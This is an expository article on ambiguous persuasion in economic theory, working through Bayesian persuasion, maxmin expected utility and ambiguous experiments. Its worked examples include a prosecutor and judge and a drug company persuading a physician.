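# Ambiguous persuasion with maxmin expected utility

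## Bayesian persuasion and maxmin expected utility, 1989 to 2011

Ambiguous persuasion is a topic in economic theory that draws on game theory and the theory of decision under uncertainty. A sender designs a test, study or investigation to produce evidence about an unknown fact, and a receiver sees the result and chooses an action that matters to both of them. The sender cannot pay the receiver or lie about the result. In the ambiguous version of the problem, the sender may also leave open which of several designs produced the result, so that neither party knows quite how to interpret it.

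The topic combines two older theories. The first is Bayesian persuasion, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which both parties attach a definite probability to everything they don't know. The second is maxmin expected utility (MEU), a rule for people who cannot settle on one probability and who judge each option by its worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989.

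### The persuasion game

The unknown fact is the state of the world, ω, one of finitely many. Before any evidence arrives, sender and receiver share a prior: a probability μ₀(ω) for each state, none of them zero. The sender then picks an experiment, which consists of a list of possible messages and, for each state, the probability of each message in that state. Write π(m|ω) for the probability of message m in state ω. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call this object a signal; other writers speak of devices or information structures.) The receiver knows which experiment the sender chose, sees the message, and works out the posterior, meaning the probabilities of the states given that message. Bayes' rule supplies it:

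μₘ(ω) = π(m|ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(m|ω′) μ₀(ω′), with the sum running over all states ω′.

The receiver then takes whichever action has the highest expected payoff under the posterior.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. With no investigation, the judge acquits because the defendant is more likely to be innocent. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to a conviction in 30 percent of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor doubles that to 60 percent. It returns the message g (for "guilty") whenever the defendant is guilty; when the defendant is innocent, it returns g with probability 3/7 and i (for "innocent") with probability 4/7. The total probability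 of g is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge's posterior probability of guilt after g is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict.

So the judge, acting rationally, convicts in 60 percent of cases, despite knowing that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty and knowing why the prosecutor chose this investigation. The judge reaches the just verdict in 70 percent of cases: the 30 percent in which the defendant is guilty, plus the 40 percent in which the defendant is innocent and the message is i. Acquitting everybody would also give the just verdict in 70 percent of cases, so the whole benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor.

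At a posterior of exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. This assumption has little effect on the result in the example. If the investigation returned g for innocent defendants slightly less often than 3/7, the judge would strictly prefer to convict on g, and the conviction rate would be only slightly below 60 percent.

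The commitment assumption matters much more. The sender fixes the experiment before learning anything about the state, and the receiver sees the true message whatever it is. If a prosecutor could report g regardless of the findings, g would not convince the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow grant that the assumption is strong, and point to settings where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools announce a grading policy and then follow it. Drug trial sponsors must submit the design to the regulator in advance, and departing from it invalidates the study. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the possible outcomes of the game stay the same if the sender can conceal results, as long as whatever the sender discloses is verifiable, and that a sender who has run the optimal experiment never wants to gather more evidence after seeing the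 result. Without commitment, the sender's gain in the model is still an upper bound on what the sender could gain from any other form of communication with the same payoffs.

### The sender's best payoff

In the courtroom example, the posterior probability of guilt is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so its average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the prior. The average posterior always equals the prior, because a posterior multiplied by the probability of its message is the joint probability of message and state, and summing over messages gives the prior probability of the state. Evidence that sometimes makes a judge surer of guilt must therefore make the judge less sure at other times. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior.

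The converse also holds, and it is what makes the condition useful: every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors comes from some experiment. Suppose the sender wants posterior μₘ to arise with probability τ(μₘ). Then the experiment

π(m|ω) = μₘ(ω) τ(μₘ) / μ₀(ω)

does the job. For message g and an innocent defendant it gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, the number above. The sender can therefore forget about experiments for a while and choose directly among the ways of splitting the prior into posteriors.

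A second simplification is that the sender loses nothing by restricting messages to recommendations such as "convict" and "acquit". In any experiment, the sender can merge all the messages after which the receiver takes the same action a into a single message, "take a". The posterior after the merged message is a weighted average of the posteriors after the old ones. For a given action, the receiver's expected payoff is linear in the posterior, so if a was at least as good as every alternative at each of the old posteriors, it is at least as good at their average. The receiver therefore follows the recommendation, each action occurs in each state as often as before, and neither player's payoff changes. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, call an experiment obedient when its messages are recommendations that the receiver finds it best to follow.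 The merging argument requires the receiver to have one posterior after each message. If the receiver has several and judges each action by its worst expected payoff across them, payoffs are no longer linear in beliefs. The result may then fail, and where it does hold it needs a new proof.

The sender must now find the best split of the prior. When both players hold a posterior μ, the receiver takes the best action at μ, and the sender's expected payoff from that action is v(μ), the sender's indirect utility. In the courtroom example, v is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. An experiment that produces posteriors μ₁, μ₂ and so on with probabilities τ₁, τ₂ and so on gives the sender τ₁v(μ₁) + τ₂v(μ₂) + …. The sender can choose any posteriors and probabilities that satisfy Bayes plausibility.

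This has a geometric form. Draw the graph of v, with beliefs along the horizontal axis and payoffs up the vertical one. A weighted average of points on the graph is a point whose horizontal position is the average posterior and whose height is the average payoff. Bayes plausibility fixes the horizontal position at the prior. The payoffs within the sender's reach are then the heights, along the vertical line through μ₀, of the points in the convex hull of the graph (the smallest convex set that contains it). Taking the highest such point at every belief defines the concave closure of v:

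V(μ) = sup { z : the point (μ, z) lies in the convex hull of the graph of v }.

V is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. Kamenica and Gentzkow's central result is that the sender's best payoff is V(μ₀), so the sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v(μ₀). In the courtroom example, V is 0 when the defendant is certainly innocent, rises linearly to 1 at a probability of guilt of 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6 and v is 0. The probabilities of guilt at the two ends of the sloping segment, 0 and 0.5, are the sender's optimal posteriors. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had earlier used the same function, which they called the concavification, in their theory of repeated games where only one of the two players knows which game they are playing.

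If v is concave, splitting the prior cannot raise the average payoff, so the sender does best to reveal nothing. If v is convex, full disclosure is optimal. In most interesting problems v is neither, because it jumps where a receiver with finitely many actions switches from one to another. For these problems, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains from persuasion if there is some belief that the sender, if privately holding it, would want to share with the receiver, and if the receiver strictly prefers one action to all others at the prior. The sender can then move the receiver's belief slightly in the unhelpful direction without changing the action, which makes it possible to induce a helpful belief some of the time.

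Two features of the courtroom solution carry over to other problems. First, when the judge acquits, which is the action the prosecutor likes least, the judge is certain that it's the right one. If some guilty defendants were acquitted, the prosecutor could switch their results from i to g, which would win more convictions and make g more persuasive. Second, when the judge convicts, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the judge strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could send g for a few more innocent defendants and the judge would still convict.

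### Unknown probabilities and the worst case

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment that casts doubt on an assumption behind everything so far, that people have probabilities to update. Gilboa and Schmeidler open with a version that has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and there is no further information about urn B. One ball is drawn at random from each urn, and a person ranks four bets that each pay $100 if they win: black from A, red from A, black from B and red from B. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

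No probability fits that ranking. Let q be the probability of drawing black from urn B. Preferring black from A to black from B means that q is less than 1/2, and preferring red from A to red from B means that 1 − q is less than 1/2. These inequalities can't both hold, so the person isn't acting on a best guess for q. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known, and they call the dislike of it ambiguity aversion.

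Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information to form one prior for urn B, considers a whole set of priors possible, and values each bet at the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it. Let an act f be a rule that assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s, let u be a utility function, and let C be a set of probability distributions P over the states. The value of f under maxmin expected utility is

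J(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

and the person picks the act with the highest J. The name describes the procedure: maximise the minimum. If C holds just one distribution, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose utility equals dollars and the person thinks the probability of black from urn B is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on black from B is worth 40, its expected value if black has probability 0.4. A bet on red from B is also worth 40, because its worst case is a 0.6 probability of black. Either bet on urn A is worth 50. These values reproduce Ellsberg's pattern without assuming total ignorance. If C ran from 0 to 1, both bets on B would be worth nothing, so how cautious a maxmin chooser looks depends heavily on how wide the set is. Only the ends of the range matter, since expected utility is linear in the probability and reaches its minimum at an end.

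A maxmin chooser also values hedging, which does not benefit an expected-utility maximiser in this situation. A fair coin toss between the two bets on urn B gives a one-half chance of $100 whichever colour is drawn. It is worth 50 under every distribution in C, ten more than the maxmin value of either bet. The mixture is worth more because a low probability of black hurts one bet and helps the other, so no single distribution is the worst case for both. In general, the minimum of a mixture is at least as high as the mixture of the minimums, and it is higher whenever the components don't share a worst case.

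Gilboa and Schmeidler express this taste for mixtures in an axiom they call uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two acts, then any mixture of the two, formed state by state, is at least as good as either. Their certainty-independence axiom covers mixtures with a constant act, which pays the same in every state. A person who prefers f to g must still prefer f after both are mixed with a constant act in the same proportion. The classical independence axiom, which underlies expected utility, extends this requirement to mixtures with any act, and the urns show why that is too strong for someone who cares about ambiguity. Black from A is worth 50 and black from B is worth 40. When each is mixed half and half with red from B, the first mixture is worth 25 + 20 = 45, while the second is a perfect hedge worth 50. The ranking reverses because red from B hedges the bet on black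 from B but not the bet on black from A. Mixing with a constant act leaves rankings unchanged because a constant act hedges neither bet.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that these two axioms, together with three standard ones, are equivalent to the maxmin formula. The standard axioms are that preferences are complete and transitive, that they are continuous, and that an act which is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. If the person is not indifferent between all acts, the closed and convex set C is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The proof begins with constant acts, where certainty-independence reduces to classical independence and yields u. Each remaining act is then assigned the utility of the constant act that the person finds equally good. The axioms imply that this value rises when payoffs rise, scales with them, and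 increases by the same amount as the payoffs when every state's payoff increases equally. Uncertainty aversion adds that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. A function with all these properties is the minimum of a family of linear functions, because a separating-hyperplane argument finds, for each act, a linear function that equals it at that act and is nowhere below it. Each linear function is an expectation under some probability distribution, and collecting these distributions gives C.

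The set of distributions can represent one person's unsettled opinion, in which case it need not contain every logically possible distribution. It can also be the list of distributions in a statistical problem, fixed from outside, in which case the theorem gives a foundation for the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. The second interpretation is closer to ambiguous persuasion, where the sender's announcement determines the list. It also makes the rule harsher, because the receiver may not exclude distributions that seem far-fetched.

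### A physician, a brand-name drug and a generic

*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) gives an example that can be solved by hand under both theories. A drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug rather than a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug always works, while the generic is equally likely to be effective or ineffective. An effective treatment is worth 3 to the physician and an ineffective one is worth 0. The brand-name drug costs 2 and the generic costs nothing. The company gets 1 if the physician prescribes the brand-name drug and 0 otherwise.

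| Physician's choice | Generic is effective | Generic is ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | company 1, physician 1 | company 1, physician 1 |
| Generic | company 0, physician 3 | company 0, physician 0 |

A Bayesian physician believes the generic is ineffective with probability q. The generic has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) and the brand has a certain payoff of 1, so the physician prescribes the brand when q is at least 2/3. At the prior of 1/2, the generic's expected payoff is 3/2, so the physician prescribes it without further evidence. The company's indirect utility is 0 for q below 2/3 and 1 otherwise. Its concave closure is 3q/2 up to q = 2/3 and 1 above that, so it equals 3/4 at the prior.

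The company does this by splitting the prior into posteriors of 0 and 2/3. It commissions a trial that always reports "ineffective" when the generic is ineffective, and does so half of the time when the generic is effective. The probability of that report is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the probability that the generic is ineffective given the report is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The physician is then indifferent and prescribes the brand. The trial reports "effective" with the remaining probability of 1/4, in which case the physician is certain that the generic works and the company loses the sale.

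No single experiment does better. Every message that leads the physician to choose the brand must leave q at 2/3 or more. If such messages arrive with total probability b, they contribute at least 2b/3 to the average posterior, which must equal 1/2. So b cannot exceed 3/4. This is the Bayesian benchmark for the example, the most the sender can get from one unambiguous experiment.

| Evidence | Probability of the brand | Physician's expected payoff |
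|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/2 |
| Full disclosure | 1/2 | 2 |
| The company's best experiment | 3/4 | 3/2 |

The physician's expected payoff is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/2, the same as with no trial. As with the judge, the evidence at most makes the physician indifferent, so ignoring it and always prescribing the generic would be just as good. A Bayesian receiver can't lose on average from a free experiment, because they can always disregard the message. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, poses a problem with the same Bayesian solution. A politician wants a voter to stick with the status quo, and the best experiment again leaves posteriors of 0 and 2/3 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4.

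A maxmin physician might think that q could lie anywhere between a lower and an upper value. The brand is still worth 1, but the generic is worth 3 × (1 − the upper value), since its worst case is the distribution that makes it most likely to be ineffective. The physician therefore prescribes the brand whenever the upper value is at least 2/3, whatever the lower value. If the range runs from 0.2 to 0.7, the generic is worth 0.9, so the physician prescribes the brand. A Bayesian with a belief of 0.45, the middle of that range, would value the generic at 1.65 and prescribe it. Tossing a coin between the two drugs wouldn't help the maxmin physician, because the brand gives the same payoff in both states and so doesn't hedge against the generic's failure.

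The company therefore only needs to leave this physician unable to rule out a sufficiently low probability that the generic is effective. It does not need to convince the physician that the generic is probably ineffective. A single experiment with a known prior cannot do this after every message, because its posteriors must average to 1/2. With a set of experiments, when neither party knows which one is in use, the posteriors must average to 1/2 only within each experiment. The 1989 axioms do not specify how the physician's beliefs respond to a message from such a set, because they cover only choices made at a single moment, before any information arrives.

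## The first model of ambiguous persuasion, 2014 to 2019

A model of ambiguous messages needs a rule for updating a set of beliefs. Bose and Renou (2014), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, used full Bayesian updating, in which the listener updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and keeps all the results. They studied mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules, such as auction formats, that lead people with private information to behave as a designer wants. They asked whether the designer could benefit from deliberately creating ambiguity in a situation that had none.

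A 2011 working paper with the same title contains an example that later work on persuasion reuses almost unchanged. Two players each have a private type, θ or θ′, and each believes that the other has type θ with probability 2/3. The designer wants to pick an outcome that depends on both types, so both players must report truthfully. For a player of type θ, telling the truth gives a payoff of 2 if the other player is also θ and 1 if not, while lying gives 3 or 0. If p is the probability that the other player is θ, the expected payoff is 1 + p from telling the truth and 3p from lying. At p = 2/3, lying gives 2 and telling the truth gives only 5/3, and no ordinary mechanism can remove this incentive to lie.

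The designer now adds a preliminary round in which each player reports a type to a communication device and receives the message ω or ω′. The device works in one of two ways. Either ω means that the other player reported θ and ω′ means that they reported θ′, or the meanings are reversed. Since the player doesn't know which way the device works, the updated beliefs after either message are p = 1 and p = 0. In the worst case, telling the truth now gives a payoff of 1 and lying gives 0, so a maxmin player tells the truth. Bose and Renou then characterise every outcome rule that a designer can implement with such devices. In the supplement to the 2014 article, they acknowledge that the extra power requires dynamic inconsistency. Before hearing a message, the same player would have planned to lie.

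Linda Sass and Frank Riedel brought deliberate ambiguity into ordinary games at about the same time. Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, lets a player choose a move by drawing from an urn of a hundred red and blue balls, of which between thirty and fifty are red. Players can't look into their own urns, so they know no more about their next move than their opponents do. In one example, a peace negotiation, the only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) ends in war, but with urns there is also an equilibrium that ends in peace. Ambiguity can help a maxmin player only by changing what the others do, and the same is true for a sender. If the others' behaviour stays fixed, the worst case over a set of strategies is the payoff from one strategy in the set, which the player could have used alone.

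### The model

Beauchêne and colleagues added ambiguous devices to Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion game in a 2019 *Journal of Economic Theory* article. The states and the shared prior μ₀ are unchanged. The sender still commits, but now to an ambiguous experiment, which is a finite set of experiments π₁, …, π_K that all use the same list of messages. One experiment in the set will produce the message, and neither player knows which.

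To explain how a sender could be ignorant of its own test, Beauchêne and colleagues imagine that the sender gives the K experiments to a credible third party, who draws a ball from an urn. The balls are labelled from 1 to K in unknown proportions, and the third party runs the experiment whose label is drawn. Both players see the message but not the ball. If the third party rolled a fair die instead, this would be equivalent to a single experiment, the average of the K experiments, and the theory of 2011 would apply. Cheng adds that the third party could also choose at its own discretion, as long as the sender has no influence over the choice. Otherwise, the receiver could work out from the sender's interests which experiment it had picked.

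This requires more than the vagueness in the everyday examples that motivate the model. Beauchêne and colleagues mention a company that reports trial data without making clear how it generated them. The company normally knows how it ran the trial, and a physician can ask which method would have suited the company best. The model applies only if the company has given up its choice of method.

After message m, full Bayesian updating gives the receiver one posterior, μᵏₘ, for each experiment πₖ. These posteriors form the set Pₘ. The receiver chooses after seeing the message (an interim choice) and judges each action by its worst expected payoff over Pₘ. The best action by this standard is â(Pₘ), with ties broken in the sender's favor, as before. The message therefore affects the receiver's action only through Pₘ.

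The sender also has maxmin preferences, but judges the ambiguous experiment before any message arrives. Its payoff is the lowest that any of the K experiments gives, with the receiver's reactions taken into account:

min over k of Σ μ₀(ω) Σ πₖ(m|ω) v(â(Pₘ), ω), with the sums running over states ω and messages m.

The sender takes the worst case over experiments once, for the whole plan, while the receiver takes it separately after each message, and a different experiment may be the worst each time. Because the sender is cautious too, ambiguity has a downside for it, and it isn't obvious in advance that the sender would ever want to create any.

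The model also requires common support, meaning that a message with positive probability under one experiment must have positive probability under all of them. Without this condition, the receiver couldn't always update beliefs under every experiment, because Bayes' rule is undefined for a message of probability zero. The condition also prevents a message from revealing which experiment produced it.

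Under full Bayesian updating, ambiguous evidence can leave the receiver less certain than before whatever the message, which no single experiment can do. Beauchêne and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the statistics literature, where the effect is called dilation. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the observer doesn't know how the tosses are related; the second "toss" might just be turning the coin over. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After seeing the first result, whether heads or tails, the observer has to consider every probability from 0 to 1.

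### The drug company gets every prescription

The drug company's best single experiment wins the prescription with probability 3/4, when the brand is worth 1 to the physician for certain and the generic is worth 3 or 0. Suppose the company commits to these two experiments instead:

| | Generic is effective | Generic is ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | message e | message i |
| Experiment 2 | message i | message e |

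Each experiment reveals the truth to anyone who knows which one is in use, but the physician doesn't know. After message i, the probability q that the generic is ineffective is 1 under experiment 1 and 0 under experiment 2. The two values are reversed after message e. Either message therefore leaves the physician with the posteriors 0 and 1, so the generic has a worst-case value of 0 while the brand is still worth 1. The physician always prescribes the brand and gets an average payoff of 1, rather than the 3/2 from ignoring the trial. The company gets 1, the highest possible payoff, under both experiments, so its worst case is also 1.

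The gain grows as the brand's cost rises. If the brand cost 2.9 instead of 2, a Bayesian physician would prescribe it only when q was at least 2.9/3, and the best single experiment would reach that threshold with probability 0.5/(2.9/3), or about 0.52. With the ambiguous experiment, the physician would still always prescribe the brand, since it would be worth 0.1 and the generic 0.

At the original price, the company doesn't need to create complete ignorance. Experiment 1 can return the correct label with probability 2/3 in each state, and experiment 2 can do the same with the labels swapped. Each message then leaves the physician with two possible posteriors, 1/3 and 2/3, and the higher one is just high enough for a maxmin physician to prescribe the brand. A fairly inaccurate trial is enough as long as the physician can't tell whether its labels are swapped.

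### Which posteriors the sender can produce

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender can produce any posteriors that average to the prior. Beauchêne and colleagues extend this to ambiguous experiments with what they call a splitting lemma. Suppose the sender wants message m to lead to posterior μᵏₘ under experiment k, and has a complete list of such wishes, one for each message and experiment. Some ambiguous experiment produces the whole list exactly when each experiment k has message probabilities τᵏ(m) with

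Σ τᵏ(m) μᵏₘ = μ₀,

where the sum runs over messages, and the same messages have positive probability for every k.

The proof applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's result on Bayes-plausible posteriors to each experiment in turn.

Common support is the only condition in the lemma that links one experiment to another. The sender can therefore pair an encouraging posterior from one experiment with a discouraging posterior from another under the same message, and how often the message is sent can also differ greatly between the two. A single experiment does not allow this. In the drug example, the company paired every posterior of q = 0 with a posterior of q = 1.

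The sender still can't produce some lists of posteriors. With two states and two messages, an informative experiment must have one posterior below the prior and one above it. If the prior is 1/8, no experiment can produce only the posteriors 1/4 and 3/4, and adding a second experiment doesn't change that.

### The value theorem

The drug example is special because the company's favourite action is also the physician's safest. Beauchêne and colleagues add a third option to show what happens when the two differ. The physician chooses among a competitor's generic, the company's old, reliable drug, and its new drug, which may be good or poor.

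| Physician's choice | New drug is poor | New drug is good |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | company −1, physician 3 | company −1, physician −1 |
| Old drug | company 0, physician 2 | company 0, physician 2 |
| New drug | company 1, physician −1 | company 1, physician 3 |

Let p be the probability that the new drug is good. To a Bayesian physician, the generic is worth 3 − 4p, the old drug 2, and the new drug 4p − 1. The physician therefore chooses the generic when p is below 1/4, the new drug when p is at least 3/4, and the old drug in between. With a prior of 1/2, the company's best single experiment leads to posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability. The physician then prescribes the old and new drugs half the time each, so the Bayesian benchmark is 1/2.

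A maxmin physician with two posteriors judges the new drug by the smaller posterior and the generic by the larger. So the physician prescribes the new drug only if both posteriors are at least 3/4, the generic only if both are below 1/4, and the old drug otherwise. Tossing a coin between the generic and the new drug would hedge perfectly, but it is worth only 1 in each state, less than the old drug.

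To find the best the company can do, Beauchêne and colleagues define an interim value function v₁(μ¹, μ²). It is the sender's expected payoff according to the first posterior, μ¹, when the receiver responds to both. They take its concave closure V₁, as in the Bayesian theory but over pairs of beliefs, and then maximise over the second belief:

V̄(μ) = max over μ² of V₁(μ, μ²).

The main result is that the sender's best payoff from ambiguous persuasion is V̄(μ₀), so the sender gains from ambiguity exactly when V̄(μ₀) exceeds the Bayesian value V(μ₀). The sender can achieve as much with two experiments as with any larger number.

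Both steps are maximisations, so their order doesn't matter, and the reverse order is easier by hand. For each posterior p under experiment 1, we first find the companion posterior under experiment 2 that leads to the action the company likes best. If p is at least 3/4, a companion of 3/4 leads to the new drug and a payoff of 1. If p is below 3/4, no companion leads to the new drug, but one of 1/4 or more leads to the old drug and a payoff of 0, even at p = 0, where the physician would choose the generic under experiment 1 alone. With the best companions, the company's payoff is therefore 0 for p below 3/4 and 1 from there on, and never −1. The concave closure of this function is 4p/3 up to p = 3/4 and 1 above that, which gives 2/3 at the prior of 1/2.

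The company can't do better than this. In any ambiguous experiment, its worst-case payoff is at most its payoff under the most favourable member, π₁. After each message, the payoff under π₁ is at most what the best companion posterior would allow. The posteriors of π₁ average to the prior, so the overall payoff is at most the concave closure at the prior, V̄(μ₀).

The converse, that the company can actually get 2/3, is more surprising. The calculation suggests the following pair of experiments, with messages L and H:

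| | Posterior after L | Posterior after H | Probability of H | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Experiment 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Experiment 1 produces L with probability 2/3 if the new drug is poor and never if it is good. Experiment 2 is the best single experiment. The physician prescribes the old drug after L and the new one after H, so the company's payoff is the probability of H. This is 2/3 under experiment 1, the value in the theorem, and 1/2 under experiment 2. A maxmin company uses the lower payoff, 1/2, so ambiguity does not yet give it more than experiment 2 alone.

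The companions can also violate the condition in the splitting lemma. With a prior of 1/8, the formula gives V̄ = 1/6, against a Bayesian value of −1/2. Experiment 1 should produce posteriors of 0 and 3/4 with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6. The companions, 1/4 and 3/4, are both above the prior, so no second experiment can produce them on their own. Beauchêne and colleagues solve this by adding a third message, R. Experiment 1 sends R with a tiny probability ε in either state, leaving the posterior at 1/8, while experiment 2 sends it with probability 3/4 and leaves a posterior of 0. Experiment 2 is now feasible because 1/8 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/8. The physician responds to R with the generic, which hardly matters under experiment 1, where R is rare. Under experiment 2, the company's payoff falls to 1/8 − 3/4 = −5/8. The gap between the best and worst cases is now much wider, but the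 theorem still assigns the company the best-case payoff.

### Synonyms

The company closes the gap by creating a copy m\* of each message m and replacing π₁ and π₂ with two new experiments, ρ₁ and ρ₂. The table gives the probabilities of m and m\* in each state, for some number α between 0 and 1.

| Message | Under ρ₁ | Under ρ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| m | α × probability of m under π₁ | (1 − α) × probability of m under π₂ |
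| m\* | (1 − α) × probability of m under π₂ | α × probability of m under π₁ |

Consider the posteriors first. After m, Bayes' rule applied to ρ₁ gives

απ₁(m|ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ απ₁(m|ω′) μ₀(ω′) = μ¹ₘ(ω),

because α cancels. In the same way, 1 − α cancels under ρ₂ and leaves μ²ₘ(ω). After the copy m\*, ρ₁ gives μ²ₘ and ρ₂ gives μ¹ₘ. The set of posteriors is the same after m and m\*, and it is the same as in the original pair of experiments, so the receiver takes the same action as before. Messages that lead to the same set of posteriors are synonyms.

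Now take the sender's payoff. Let w₁ and w₂ be its payoffs under π₁ and π₂, given the receiver's response to the pair. Since m and m\* lead to the same action, the sender can add their probabilities. Under ρ₁ it gets

Σ μ₀(ω) Σ [απ₁(m|ω) + (1 − α)π₂(m|ω)] v(â(Pₘ), ω) = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂.

Under ρ₂ the same two terms appear in the bracket in the opposite order, so the payoff is again αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂. The sender's payoff no longer depends on which experiment is in use. If w₁ > w₂, the payoff rises toward w₁ as α approaches 1.

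Both ρ₁ and ρ₂ run π₁ with probability α and π₂ with probability 1 − α, and these odds are known. They differ only in whether the results of π₁ come out as plain or starred messages, so only this labelling is ambiguous. The labelling doesn't matter to the sender, because the receiver reacts to m and m\* in the same way, but the receiver needs it to interpret the message. The pair works like a coin toss between the red and black bets on Ellsberg's urn, which is worth the same whatever the urn contains.

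In the three-drug example, w₁ is 2/3 and w₂ is 1/2, so the company's payoff under both new experiments is 0.65 when α = 0.9 and 0.665 when α = 0.99. For the prior of 1/8, with α = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the payoff is about 0.147, close to the theoretical 1/6 even though the original experiment 2 gives a very poor result. With more than two experiments, the company makes one copy of the message list for each. It gives weight α to the most favourable experiment, divides the rest equally among the others, and rotates the assignment of lists so that every new experiment has the same payoff.

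In the three-drug example, the company's payoff approaches 2/3 as α rises towards 1, but never reaches it. At α = 1, ρ₁ would produce only plain messages and ρ₂ only starred ones, so common support would fail and the physician would know which experiment was in use. After L or L\* the posterior would be 0, the physician would prescribe the generic, and the company's payoff would drop to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The two-drug example doesn't have this problem, because its messages e and i are already synonyms and both experiments give the company 1.

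The collapse points to what seems the least convincing part of the construction, which is that full Bayesian updating ignores how well each experiment predicted the message. At α = 0.99, message L has a probability of 0.33 under ρ₁ and 0.005 under ρ₂, so it is 66 times as likely under ρ₁. Full Bayesian updating still treats the posterior of 1/4 from ρ₂ the same way as the posterior of 0 from ρ₁, and only the posterior of 1/4 stops the physician from prescribing the generic. A physician who kept only the experiment that better predicted the message would prescribe the generic after both L and L\*.

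Beauchêne and colleagues show that the value theorem still holds under many changes in the players' attitudes to ambiguity. Synonyms give the sender the same payoff under every experiment, so the sender's attitude is irrelevant as long as the sender values an ambiguous experiment somewhere between its worst and best cases. The receiver's attitude matters only because it determines which action the receiver takes at each set of posteriors. If the physician in the two-drug example judged the generic by its best case, the company would gain nothing from ambiguity.

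"Ambiguous Persuasion" also considers a physician who replaces the range of posteriors with its midpoint. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and this physician prescribes the brand when the midpoint is at least 7/8. The best single experiment then leads to a prescription with probability 4/7. An ambiguous experiment can get arbitrarily close to 2/3 by making the posterior range from 3/4 to 1 after one type of message and leaving it at 0 after the other. The company gains even though this physician isn't cautious and gives the good and bad ends of the range equal weight. This suggests that part of the company's advantage comes from the receiver ignoring how likely the message was under each experiment, and not from fear of the worst case.

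### When synonyms are necessary

Synonyms are only one way to build a good ambiguous experiment, so Beauchêne and colleagues ask whether the sender could do without them. They call two messages weak synonyms if the receiver takes the same action after both, even if the posteriors differ. They find that, outside some knife-edge cases, either the sender gains nothing from ambiguity or the optimal ambiguous experiment uses weak synonyms. So that "optimal" makes sense even when the best payoff can only be approached, they allow any posterior after a message that an experiment never produces.

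The three-drug example shows why. Suppose the company uses at most one message for each drug. At least one posterior after the old-drug message must be 1/4 or higher, or the physician would choose the generic. In the experiment that produces this posterior, the old drug comes with a posterior of at least 1/4 and the new drug with one of at least 3/4, as a Bayesian physician would require. That experiment can't give the company more than the Bayesian benchmark of 1/2, and a maxmin company gets no more than its worst experiment gives. With two messages for the old drug, each experiment can have its posterior of 0 after a different message, so this limit no longer applies.

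The general proof starts from an optimal ambiguous experiment without weak synonyms. Every member must give the sender V̄(μ₀), because otherwise the sender could use synonyms to raise the lowest payoff. Within each member, every combination of an action and a posterior that occurs with positive probability must lie on the line (with more than two states, the hyperplane) that touches V̄ at the prior, because a combination below it would pull the member's average under V̄(μ₀).

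Suppose some action occurs under experiment 1 but never under experiment 2, and lower the sender's payoff from that action slightly. Experiment 2 gives the same payoff as before, so the optimal value and the line don't change, but the combination under experiment 1 falls below the line. This contradicts Beauchêne and colleagues' assumption that such small changes don't push combinations off the line. Both experiments must therefore lead to the same actions. A similar change, which lowers the payoff from an action in one state and raises it in the others, shows that each action must come with the same posterior under both experiments. With only one message per action, the receiver is left with a single posterior after every message, so a single experiment could do everything the set does.

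The proof also requires V̄ to have no kink at the prior. These assumptions exclude cases such as two actions so similar that they are interchangeable, so that messages recommending one or the other could serve as synonyms. Such cases are coincidences that a small change in payoffs would remove.

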